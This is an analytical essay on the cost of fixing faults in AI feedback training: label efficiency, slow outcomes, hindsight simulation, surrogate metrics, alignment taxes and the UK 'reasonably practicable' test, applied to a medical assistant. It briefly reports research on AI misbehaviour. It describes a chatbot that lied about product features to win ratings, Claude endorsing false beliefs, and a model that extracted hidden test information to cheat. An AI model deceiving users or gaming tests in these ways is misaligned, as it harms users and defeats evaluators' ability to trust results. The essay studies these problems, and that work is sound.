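A fault whose repair cost grows exponentially is formally cost-bound, because C(ε), the least cost of bringing it within the tolerance, is finite. But in the patient example, expert labels would cost about $110 trillion for forty facts, roughly the world's annual economic output, and about a thousand times as much for fifty.

No real developer can afford to fix a fault when the cost of fixing it grows exponentially, so in practice it is as unfixable as a fault that no budget could remove, but the two call for different responses. If the labels don't contain the answer, as when comparisons can't reveal which groups hold which values, the developer needs another kind of data. If the problem is exponential cost, that cost may disappear if someone finds a pattern that connects the cases.

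### What better selection of examples can save

One fact about a patient often has the same implications regardless of the others. A penicillin allergy, for instance, rules out the same antibiotics whether or not the patient also has asthma. Worst-case bounds describe the hardest problems of a given size, and medical advice is probably much more regular than those problems.

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) reduce the number of comparisons needed by assuming that quality is a weighted sum of d known features. The total shortfall from the best possible behaviour over T comparisons then grows roughly as √(d³T). To keep the average shortfall constant, the number of comparisons has to grow in proportion to d³, so going from 30 features to 60 takes about eight times as many. If every combination of features needed its own label,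 it would take a billion times as many. A second version of their method picks the most informative comparisons in batches, and in their experiments it performed about as well with far fewer comparisons. But keeping the growth in comparisons this low depends mostly on the weighted-sum assumption, and a weighted sum can't represent the danger of combining two drugs that are safe alone unless someone adds that combination as a feature.

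Raters' comparisons also provide little information about what a good answer looks like if they are between answers from an untrained model that rarely writes anything close to one. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers collect a new batch of comparisons after each update, using the improved model's own answers. In the paper's theory, the number of labels then grows with log(1/ε), compared with at least 1/ε² for a dataset collected in advance. At ε = 0.1, those factors are about 2.3 and 100. The result assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly, which raters with limited attention do not. Developers also have to wait for labels after every update, but the paper describes another way of choosing answers that needs only two rounds.

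Their paper also cites a limit on what this can achieve. In the worst case, a model that almost never produces the best answer needs a very large number of samples to produce it even once, and raters can't prefer that answer until they see it.

Practical savings are smaller but still useful. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's predictions, and its uncertainty about them, to choose pairs of answers that are likely to differ a lot in quality. The paper reports matching or beating fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. That would cut the cost of the 100,000 expert labels in the earlier examples from $10 million to about $1.7 million, enough to make some cost-bound faults affordable to fix. Where the cost doubles with each added yes-or-no fact, a sixfold saving would cover only two or three more facts.

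Other researchers have tried to predict savings for particular problems instead of the worst case. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on the number of labels that depends on the problem, and reports tests on real preference data. According to work cited in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), choosing fewer examples may also improve the model, since too much data can lead to overfitting or expose it to harmful content. But many selection methods rely on simplified approximations of the reward model, and the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cautions that researchers have not fully studied how well these approximations work for deep neural networks.

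A method that looks for uncertainty will also tend to miss cases where the reward model is confidently wrong, such as a drug interaction that none of its training examples mentioned. People who try to make the assistant fail may find these cases. If their search raises the share of failures from one in a million to one in a hundred, finding 1,000 failures takes 100,000 checks instead of a billion, and the cost of expert checking falls from $100 billion to $10 million. OpenAI's deliberately difficult mental-health test used a milder form of this approach.

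Examples found in this way can't show how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, because the search turns up failures far more often than ordinary use does. Unless the company knows how much more often, it still needs the 3 million random checks after it has fixed the fault. Better selection can therefore greatly reduce the cost of fixing a rare failure without much reducing the cost of showing that it is gone.

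## When the quality of an answer is known only later

Suppose a patient asks the medical assistant whether to rest or exercise a sore back, and it takes 90 days to find out whether the advice helped. A company that follows 100,000 patients instead of 1,000 gets a more precise result, but no sooner. If training needs ten rounds, and each round has to wait for the outcomes of the latest version's advice, it takes 10 × 90 = 900 days, or about two and a half years, however many raters the company hires.

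The rounds can't run side by side, because each one starts from the model that the previous round produced. Ten is only an illustration. The two-round method that Kim and colleagues describe would take 180 days, if its assumptions about raters held. Other problems provably need many rounds. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers tasks with H successive steps, where a learner can collect N attempts in each round but can change its approach only between rounds. For the hardest tasks of this kind, it needs more than

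(H − 2) / (2 × ⌈log_d(N × H)⌉)

rounds to succeed reliably. Here d is the dimension of the problem, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With 100 steps, a d of 10 and a million attempts per round, the minimum is seven rounds. Ten billion attempts per round reduce it only to five. At 90 days a round, the company would pay for 10,000 times as many attempts and still wait 450 days.

### Slow checking and slow outcomes

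Some answers take a long time to judge only because they are long. Suppose one engineer needs 24 hours to check a safety report, but colleagues could share 80% of the work by taking a chapter each. The remaining 20%, checking that the chapters agree with one another, needs one person who has read everything. Ten engineers could finish in about 6.7 hours, and a hundred in about five. The total labour is still 24 hours, or $2,400 at $100 an hour, so the company gets the result sooner at little extra cost. AI assistants may make it possible to divide more of the work.

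Hiring more engineers or doctors can't make a patient's back heal faster, but following more patients can reveal some harms sooner. Suppose the assistant recommends two medicines that together cause internal bleeding in one patient in 1,000 over 90 days, with the same risk every day. The company would expect ten cases in 90 days among 10,000 patients, but ten in the first nine days among 100,000. Following more patients doesn't reveal slow-building harms sooner, such as dependence on a painkiller, because nobody has them yet on day nine.

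### Rating before the outcome

A company can avoid the wait by asking users for a rating straight away, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up clicks before the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand for the most common type. But among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. In about 50 cases, users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and they often regretted it immediately.

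Asking the same users later would not catch every mistake. In about 50 other cases, users adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of them continued to express those beliefs rather than regret. Their ratings might be just as favourable after 90 days. For this kind of harm, the company would need someone other than the user to judge the outcome.

### Hindsight simulation

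In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid waiting for the real outcome by showing evaluators a simulated one before asking for their feedback. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see every product's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask about them. For instance, a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution talks to the chatbot and then buys one of the three or none. An evaluator giving immediate feedback judges the service at that point, while one giving hindsight feedback first learns whether the television has 8K resolution.

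A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. For each task, it compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 training labels for a smaller chatbot. Liang and colleagues then measured how much the chatbot's advice actually helped. A purchase without the required feature scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's. The table gives the results for one chatbot, Llama-2-7B, trained with a reward model in the usual way. Satisfaction also runs from −1 to 1.

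| Feedback in training | Simulator of outcomes | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight | The chatbot's own, weaker model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback received almost perfect feedback from its simulated customers while selling them the wrong products. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

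Liang and colleagues also tested two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and one on hindsight feedback, with 200 people, half using each. Right after the conversation, people rated them almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 3.69 for the hindsight chatbot. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the immediate-feedback chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight chatbot's was almost unchanged at 3.71. The true benefit was −0.16 for immediate feedback and 0.43 for hindsight, and the regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, were 64% and 23%. Both chatbots learned directly from the simulated evaluator's comparisons, with no separate reward model, so this part of the study does not test RLHF in the strict sense that Casper and colleagues use.

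The method changes whose prediction determines the chatbot's reward. An evaluator who hasn't seen the outcome rates an answer by what they expect to happen, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. A simulator that never sees the conversation makes the same prediction about a television no matter how much the chatbot praised it. Liang and colleagues conclude that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead.

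But an inaccurate simulator can still teach bad advice. If it wrongly predicts that bed rest cures back pain, training will reward the assistant for persuading patients to stay in bed. The weaker simulator in the table did nearly as well as the stronger one. That is reassuring, but it was not a hard test, because the product's features were already on record when the customer asked. The simulator only had to reveal those features, whereas with back pain it would have to predict an outcome that nobody knows yet. The experiment is therefore better evidence that showing raters more information helps than that a simulator can replace a 90-day wait. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations, with many stages of cause and effect, will need simulations that adapt to the context.

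The simulation also has to run far enough into the future. Suppose each day's benefit counts γ times as much as the previous day's. *RLHS* shows that a simulation that stops after N days misses at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in benefit between two answers. If γ is 0.99, that limit is 40% after 90 days and 2.5% after a year.

### Real outcomes without raters

Developers can sometimes train a model on outcomes that are already known. In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a language model forecasts real events from information available beforehand and is rewarded according to what happened. Training improved the model's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, by 27%. Developers don't need annotators to produce the labels, and they don't have to wait for them when the events are in the past.

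Forecasting suits this approach because most events turn out the same way whatever the model predicts. But medical advice changes what patients do, and old records contain no outcomes for advice that nobody gave. A company could use the records to learn how patients fared with rest or common exercises, but not how they would fare with a programme the assistant has just invented.

*FutureWorld* (2026) stores each prediction about a future event and fills in the reward when the event resolves. Three open models improved over successive days of training, but such a system cannot learn faster than events unfold.

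Users' reactions can also show whether an answer worked, but they are easy to misread. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model shopped for simulated users and trained at night on the attempts that its judge counted as successes. Some users thanked it politely and left even though it had bought nothing. In two of five runs, the model scored 55 and 57 on a daily test after two weeks, close to the average of 62 for runs in which the judge had the true result. In the other three, the judge counted one to three polite goodbyes as successes on the first night. Scores in those runs fell to 3 or less and never recovered, because nearly all the attempts the model trained on had failed.

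### Stand-in measures

Online platforms face the same delay when they change their products. They care about how many people will still use a service in six months, but their experiments usually last a few weeks or less. So they rely on a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. For the patient with back pain, the surrogate might be how much the pain has eased after a week.

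A good stand-in could save most of the 900 days. If the company spends 90 days confirming that pain after one week predicts pain after 90 days, it can then run ten rounds of a week each. A second 90-day check on the finished assistant brings the total to 250 days. The final check matters because training on the stand-in may produce advice that reduces pain after one week but not after 90 days.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the usual conditions for predicting a late outcome in this way. Apart from a properly randomised experiment, there are two. The first, surrogacy, is

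A ⊥ Y | S, X

where A is the version of the assistant, Y the late outcome, S the stand-in and X what the company knew about the patient beforehand. In words, once we know S and X, learning which version gave the advice tells us nothing more about Y. Suppose one version recommends painkillers and another recommends exercise, and both reduce pain equally in the first week. If only exercise still helps after 90 days, the version does tell us more, and the stand-in fails. The second condition, comparability, requires the link between S and Y to be the same in the new experiment as in the data that established it.

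*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality controls, such as those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active. A company that relied on the first month's results would have removed the controls and lost activity in the long run.

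Such reversals seem to be rare. Most of the 26 experts at a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues did not consider them a common problem. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. However, two months may be too short to reveal a reversal that takes two years. The experts also agreed that reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content, which is the kind of change that training an assistant is supposed to make. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, even for checking a stand-in.

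A carefully built stand-in can still be useful. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) combined several early measurements into an index. After the first month, the index's estimates of a treatment's effect were statistically indistinguishable from those based on revenue over 18 months. Maximising early revenue alone did not detectably beat the company's existing policy. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which analyses the Netflix experiments, argues that running more and shorter tests can be worth some loss of reliability. That trade-off is reasonable for a video service, which can reverse a bad change, but less so for medical advice, which can do permanent harm.

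AI agents that run long projects raise the same problem. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulated food wholesaler that an AI model manages for 90 days. When they trained a model on a daily score meant to approximate good stock-keeping, the score rose but profit over the 90 days fell. The score treated each item and day separately, even though delivery fees, ageing stock and a shared pool of cash linked them.

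Even when everyone can see the final result, it doesn't show which decision caused it. In 323 of the simulated quarters, customers who received short deliveries ordered less in the following weeks. The AI models noted a link between the falling orders and their own short deliveries in only 69 quarters, and in only 12 of those did they also protect every customer within three days of noting it. Bansal and colleagues isolated the effect of later decisions by restarting the simulation from the same morning several times and comparing the results, but a company can't return a real patient to an earlier day.

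### Longer tasks

As AI models take on longer tasks, both checking and waiting could become more expensive. The best-known measure of task length is the 50% time horizon used by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. It is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". Only five of METR's 228 test tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

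Newer results are harder to interpret. In June, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, and METR considered none of these values reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write, in the full title of their November update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

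A time horizon measures how long people take to do a task, which may be very different from how long they take to check it. An automatic test can check 16 hours of programming in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a one-page business plan works. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most AI benchmarks, including METR's, use self-contained tasks with easily verified results, unlike much real work. Even automatic tests can need human review. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted information about hidden tests instead of solving the task properly.

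Where people do have to check the work, the cost could rise quickly. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the task, a 16-hour task needs four hours of expert time, or $400 at $100 an hour. METR estimated in January 2026 that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. A year of growth at that rate would lengthen the task to about 110 hours and raise the cost of checking it to about $2,800. The company could still divide much of that work among several experts.

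### What a release date rules out

With enough money, a company that has to release its assistant in 60 days can usually finish slow checking in time, unless too few experts exist or one person has to read too much. It can also detect harms that occur at a steady rate by following more patients. But it can't complete even one round of training on 90-day outcomes. If only those outcomes reveal a fault, and the company has no past cases, reliable simulator or tested substitute measure, it can't fix the fault before release, however much it spends. Outside testing is often even shorter. METR tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days.

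The same fault may be cost-bound over a longer period. If the company releases a new version every 60 days and follows its patients, it will know some 90-day outcomes from the first version by the time it releases the third. The company can use those outcomes to improve any advice that the versions share. But if the third version gives a new kind of advice, its first patients will follow that advice for 90 days before anyone knows whether it works.

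## What makes a cost acceptable, and to whom

Whether a fault is cheap to fix or cost-bound depends on B, the acceptable cost. The examples so far use an assumed value, such as $1 million. Choosing a real value means deciding what makes a cost worth paying and who will pay it. If the medical company skips a fix, its patients bear the consequences of the fault, and they may disagree with the company's investors about what was affordable.

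Suppose a hospital group won't use the assistant until the company shows, with 95% confidence, that it gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in a million conversations. By the rule of three, experts have to check 3 million answers without finding a failure, which costs $300 million at $100 each. The company could judge that price by any of four standards:

- **Share of spending:** B = s × Y, where Y is the developer's yearly spending and s is a fixed fraction.
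- **Parity with rivals:** B is the most the developer can pay without losing customers to a rival that skips the fix.
- **Expected harm avoided:** B = H, the money value of the harm that the developer expects the fix to prevent.
- **Legal duty:** B = F × H, where F is greater than 1. The developer owes the fix unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Investors have the most reason to care about spending and rivals, while patients have the most reason to care about harm. Some developers have to consider both groups. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic therefore can't consider only profit, but this duty doesn't set a value for B.

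### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers call the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned one, the alignment tax or safety tax. According to the EA Forum's reference page *alignment tax*, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to pay this tax and reducing it. Developers might pay it if they are persuaded individually or helped to coordinate. Reducing it means advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or making existing algorithms easier to align. To meet the hospital group's demand, the first approach would mean finding someone to fund the $300 million audit, and the second would mean finding a cheaper way to check the answers.

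Jan Leike, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, divides the cost of aligning a model into three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is the loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. The development tax is what the developer spends on researchers, computing and raters. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a newly trained model sufficiently aligned.

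Many researchers use "alignment tax" to mean only lost ability, and Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, notes that even this sense had no mathematical definition. Leike suggests measuring the tax by the extra computing an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the computing, a tax of 30%. Leike gives 40% for this case, apparently because he doesn't subtract the one attempt those tasks needed anyway.

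The cost of a fix, C(ε), has so far included money, experts' hours and waiting time, which correspond to Leike's development and deployment taxes. It has not included any loss in the model's performance. An assistant that tells everyone with a cough to see a doctor would be cheap to train and would rarely give dangerous advice, but few patients would find it useful.

Feedback can also improve performance. InstructGPT, from 2022, was OpenAI's first large-scale use of RLHF on its GPT-3 language model. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI's spending on feedback therefore made its product better as well as safer, so counting all of it as a cost of safety would be misleading.

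That spending was fairly small. Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, including raters, computing, software and researchers' time. The work took about nine months, and by the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months. He adds that most of the development cost didn't depend on the model's size, so the relative cost falls as models get more expensive. If aligning a model costs $1 million, that is 10% of the cost of a $10 million model but 1% of the cost of a $100 million one. This advantage lasts only while the same techniques work, and Leike expects them to fail once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

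### When the tax changes with capability

Owen Cotton-Barratt describes this pattern more generally in *Safety tax functions* (2024). Let k be the total a developer has invested in a technology's capability, and S(k) the total it must have invested in safety to keep a technology of that capability safe. The tax is then

τ(k) = S(k) / k

Cotton-Barratt calls some problems "once-and-done". After builders learned to use fire-resistant materials, for example, they could apply the same solution to much larger buildings. In such cases S(k) stops growing and the tax falls. Other problems, such as computer security, are ongoing. Every advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings, so S(k) keeps growing.

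These two kinds of problem can start with the same tax but lead to very different taxes as capability investment grows. Suppose a developer has invested $1 billion in capability and needs $100 million of safety work, a tax of 10%. If the problem is once-and-done, the tax falls to 1% when capability investment reaches $10 billion and to 0.1% at $100 billion. If the required safety work, S(k), instead grows in proportion to k^1.5, the tax rises to 32% and then 100% at those same levels. The exponent is invented for illustration, and Cotton-Barratt's curves are also illustrative.

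Most real problems have features of both kinds. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax will typically rise to a peak, then settle at a lower level. A developer that always devotes 10% of its resources to safety could be safe at first, unsafe for a while, and safe again later. He thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

Faults in human feedback also differ in this way. The cost of outvoting a careless rater doesn't depend on how capable the model is, so that tax should fall as developers invest more. Checking long tasks is closer to an ongoing problem, because an expert has more to check when a model can do a week's work instead of a day's.

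Cotton-Barratt also draws a separate curve for each level of risk, just as C(ε) has a separate value for each tolerance. A reader can use the curves to find the risk that remains at the tax developers are willing to pay. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, as may be true of AI safety, the curves lie far apart, so reducing the risk a little may cost much more.

The safety tax can also vary between tasks. The forum post *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, very safe AI agents only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If those agents cost ten times as much to run and handle 1% of tasks, the overall cost rises by 9%. If they cost a hundred times as much, the overall cost almost doubles. The saving also depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance, just as a company has to identify its password-handling code before it can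 send it to security specialists.

### What developers spend on human data

Developers now buy far more human data than OpenAI needed for InstructGPT, and professionals' time often costs around $100 an hour or more. Scale AI, one of the largest sellers of labelled data, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*.

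Zhu and Kang estimate that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models in 2024. They compared the combined estimated revenues of major data companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the combined reported computing costs of training six models released that year, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

The revenue total covers all of the data companies' customers, while the computing total covers only the final training runs of six models. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they exclude infrastructure and the research before a final run, but these exclusions matter a great deal. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, more than Scale AI earned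 from all its customers in 2024. In the first half of 2026, the figure was at least $5.93 billion. But the data companies' revenues leave out raters whom developers hire directly, so the true labelling cost could also be higher.

Their estimate of growth is even less reliable. They report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the labelling growth to Mercor, whose annual revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. But an extra $99 million can't explain much of the growth in a total that includes Scale AI's $870 million. The 88-fold figure is therefore probably some average of the companies' growth rates, and total spending must have grown much more slowly.

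Zhu and Kang also examine two individual models, assuming that each training example cost $100. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 examples, which would have cost $14 million, or 28 times the $500,000 spent on computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computing. They point out that data would still cost more than computing at a tenth of the assumed price. At the crowd price of $1.30, however, MiniMax-M1's examples would have cost $182,000, less than its computing. Its data and computing costs would be equal at about $3.60 an example. MiniMax doesn't report what it paid, and developers can also get examples from another AI model.

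None of these figures shows what developers spend on safety. SkyRL-SQL's examples trained it to write better queries, and Scale AI's revenue figure doesn't separate that kind of data from ratings of medical advice. A developer could double its spending on human data without having doctors review any more answers. At the earlier estimate of $180,000, the clinicians' reviews of OpenAI's mental-health work would have cost 0.02% of Scale AI's 2024 revenue.

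A single purchase can also be hard to classify, because a doctor who corrects a wrong dose makes the assistant both safer and more useful. The definition of the alignment tax suggests counting only the extra cost of safety. If a company would have spent $50 million on doctors' answers just to sell the assistant to hospitals, but spends $60 million because it also wants to prevent rare harms, the tax is $10 million. Outsiders can't calculate this from published accounts, because they don't know what the company would have spent otherwise.

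### What British law calls "reasonably practicable"

British safety law has a developed answer to how much a company should do to prevent harm. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner could leave the road unsecured only by showing that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

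The test therefore favours safety. *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for staff at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that a company may have to take a precaution even if it costs more than the harm it prevents. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

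HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses the test as a ratio. A company can rule out a precaution if

cost / benefit > F

where F is the disproportion factor. HSE sets no formula for F, but says that it starts from 1 and should be higher when the risk is greater.

HSE tells its inspectors to disregard a company's size and finances when judging whether a precaution is reasonable. A company can't refuse a precaution just because it can't afford it. It also can't rely on what its competitors do, because a practice that the whole industry follows may still fall short. But if a few companies adopt an unusually strict precaution, that alone doesn't oblige the others to follow.

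The test doesn't require zero risk or every conceivable precaution. For a new technology without established good practice, HSE expects the company to follow any relevant existing practice and then ask whether it could reasonably do more. However, HSE wrote this guidance for workplace risks such as machinery and major accidents, so applying the test to AI medical advice is an analogy, and the law may not impose this duty on AI developers.

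### A $300 million audit under four standards

The largest developers could easily afford the audit. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, and the audit would cost 0.37% of that. The revenue figure projects recent sales over a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than actual revenue over the past twelve months.

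The same company could not have paid so easily a few years earlier. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the company's revenue and operating losses, which add up to roughly what it spent on operations. The table doubles the figures for the first half of 2026 so they can be compared with full years.

| Period | Revenue | Operating spending | Audit as share of revenue | Audit as share of spending |
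|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.4 billion | 78% | 8.9% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.7 billion | 6.5% | 2.4% |
| 2026, at the first-half rate | $32.6 billion | $34.0 billion | 0.9% | 0.9% |

In 2023, the audit would have cost more than seven times Anthropic's revenue of $41 million. If the acceptable share is 5% of spending, the bottom of Leike's range for InstructGPT, the audit was too expensive for Anthropic in 2024 but cheap in 2025, at the same price.

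The same $300 million can look large again when compared with a different total. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports an operating margin of −3% for the third quarter of 2026, which is a loss of about $500 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. An audit in that quarter would have increased the loss by more than half. Anthropic might also need many audits. If it released ten versions of its assistant in a year, auditing each one separately would cost $3 billion and cover only one kind of failure.

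Whether a developer can match its rivals depends on price and delay. A developer with $81 billion in yearly revenue could recover the $300 million by raising its prices 0.37%, if it kept all its customers. That increase is far below the 10% performance tax that Leike thinks might be prohibitive in a competitive market. A developer with $100 million in yearly revenue would have to quadruple its prices to recover the same amount.

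For the large developer, delay could cost more than the audit. If each check takes an hour, the audit needs 3 million hours of expert work, or 1,500 people working full time for a year. If the new version would raise yearly revenue by 5%, or about $4 billion, a year's wait would lose the company that much, more than 13 times the price of the audit. With 18,000 experts, if the company could find that many, the wait would fall to a month and cost about $340 million.

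Anthropic seems to treat some safety measures this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but to slow development only if the whole industry does too. Hosting evaluators probably costs little compared with the company's revenue, whereas slowing down alone could give rivals a lead.

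Expected harm avoided does not depend on the developer's finances. Suppose the assistant holds ten million conversations a day and has a 20% chance of a fault that makes it give dangerous advice in five out of every million. The audit would almost certainly detect a failure rate that high. Suppose also that the company could then fix the fault at little extra cost. Without the audit, the faulty assistant would give dangerous advice 50 times a day, or 18,250 times a year. Given the 20% chance of a fault, the audit prevents an expected 3,650 dangerous answers a year.

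If one dangerous answer in 100 leads to a serious injury, and the company values preventing each injury at $5 million, then

H = 3,650 × 0.01 × $5 million ≈ $183 million

The audit costs $300 million, so it fails this standard. These inputs are invented, and the result is proportional to each of them. If the chance of a fault were 40% instead of 20%, the audit would pass.

A legal duty like the one in *Edwards* could still require the audit. Its cost is about 1.6 times its benefit, and if a court or regulator considered anything up to 3 times proportionate, the company would have to pay. But suppose skilled testers who deliberately try to make the assistant fail could find 90% of such faults for $10 million. The company would clearly have to run that search, since it would prevent about $164 million of harm. The audit would then prevent only the remaining $18 million and cost more than 16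 times that, so the company could probably refuse it. The hospital group might still want the audit, because a targeted search doesn't show how often the assistant fails in ordinary use.

This duty depends on the number of users as much as the share of spending depends on the developer's wealth. The table compares a large developer that has Anthropic's finances with two start-ups that each have $100 million in yearly revenue and spending, all without the cheaper search. The large developer's assistant and the popular start-up's each hold ten million conversations a day, and the small start-up's holds 100,000. The acceptable share of spending is 5%, and F is 3.

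| Standard | Large developer | Popular start-up | Small start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending | Acceptable (0.9%) | Too expensive (300%) | Too expensive (300%) |
| Parity with rivals | Acceptable if the delay is short | Too expensive | Too expensive |
| Expected harm avoided | Too expensive (1.6 times the benefit) | Too expensive (1.6 times) | Too expensive (164 times) |
| Legal duty | Owed | Owed | Not owed |

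If each company judges the cost against its own spending, the fault is therefore cheap for the large developer to fix but too expensive for the popular start-up. The legal duty would still require both to pay for the fix. The small start-up is no poorer than the popular one, but it would not have to pay because its assistant puts fewer people at risk.

Even if the popular start-up has a duty to audit regardless of its ability to pay, it still doesn't have $300 million. It could look for others to pay, for instance by sharing the cost of an audit with other companies that use the same assistant. It could also reduce the risk by answering fewer medical questions. If it answered only 100,000 a day, and those were no more dangerous than the ones it turned away, it would be in the small start-up's position and would no longer owe the audit.

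## Whether AI feedback and AI-assisted raters make costly fixes cheap

The popular start-up could not pay experts $300 million to check 3 million of its assistant's answers. At one cent per answer, an AI judge could check them all for $30,000. But the start-up would get the same assurance only if the judge caught the dangerous answers that experts catch.

How much an AI judge saves depends mostly on which mistakes it keeps making. In the earlier example, where the share of bad answers was 2% + 1,000/n after n crowd labels, reaching 2.1% cost $1.3 million. With an AI judge at one cent per label, it would cost $10,000. If the AI judge prefers the wrong answer on the same 2% of questions as the crowd, no number of its labels can bring the share down to 1%. If it is wrong on only 0.2% of questions, as the experts were, 125,000 labels are enough to reach 1%, at a cost of $1,250 instead of $12.5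 million for expert labels.

### What AI labels cost

An AI label can cost as little as a tenth of a cent or about twice as much as a crowd worker's. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label about 26,000 German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, estimate that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost $0.36 for each sentence of a restaurant review. They paid crowd workers £0.41 (about $0.55) per sentence for labels from three people, so the model would cost about twice as much as one worker. The $0.36 is only an estimate because the AI labels in the study came from a much cheaper model, Gemma-3-27B.

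| Task | AI label | Crowd label |
|---|---|---|
| Is a comment hostile to immigrants? | $0.001 | $0.083 |
| What does a restaurant review praise or criticise? | At most $0.0025 on the researchers' own hardware, about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro | About $0.18 |
| Which chatbot answer is better? | $0.0102 | $1.30 |
| Which summary is better? | $0.0194 | $1.30 |

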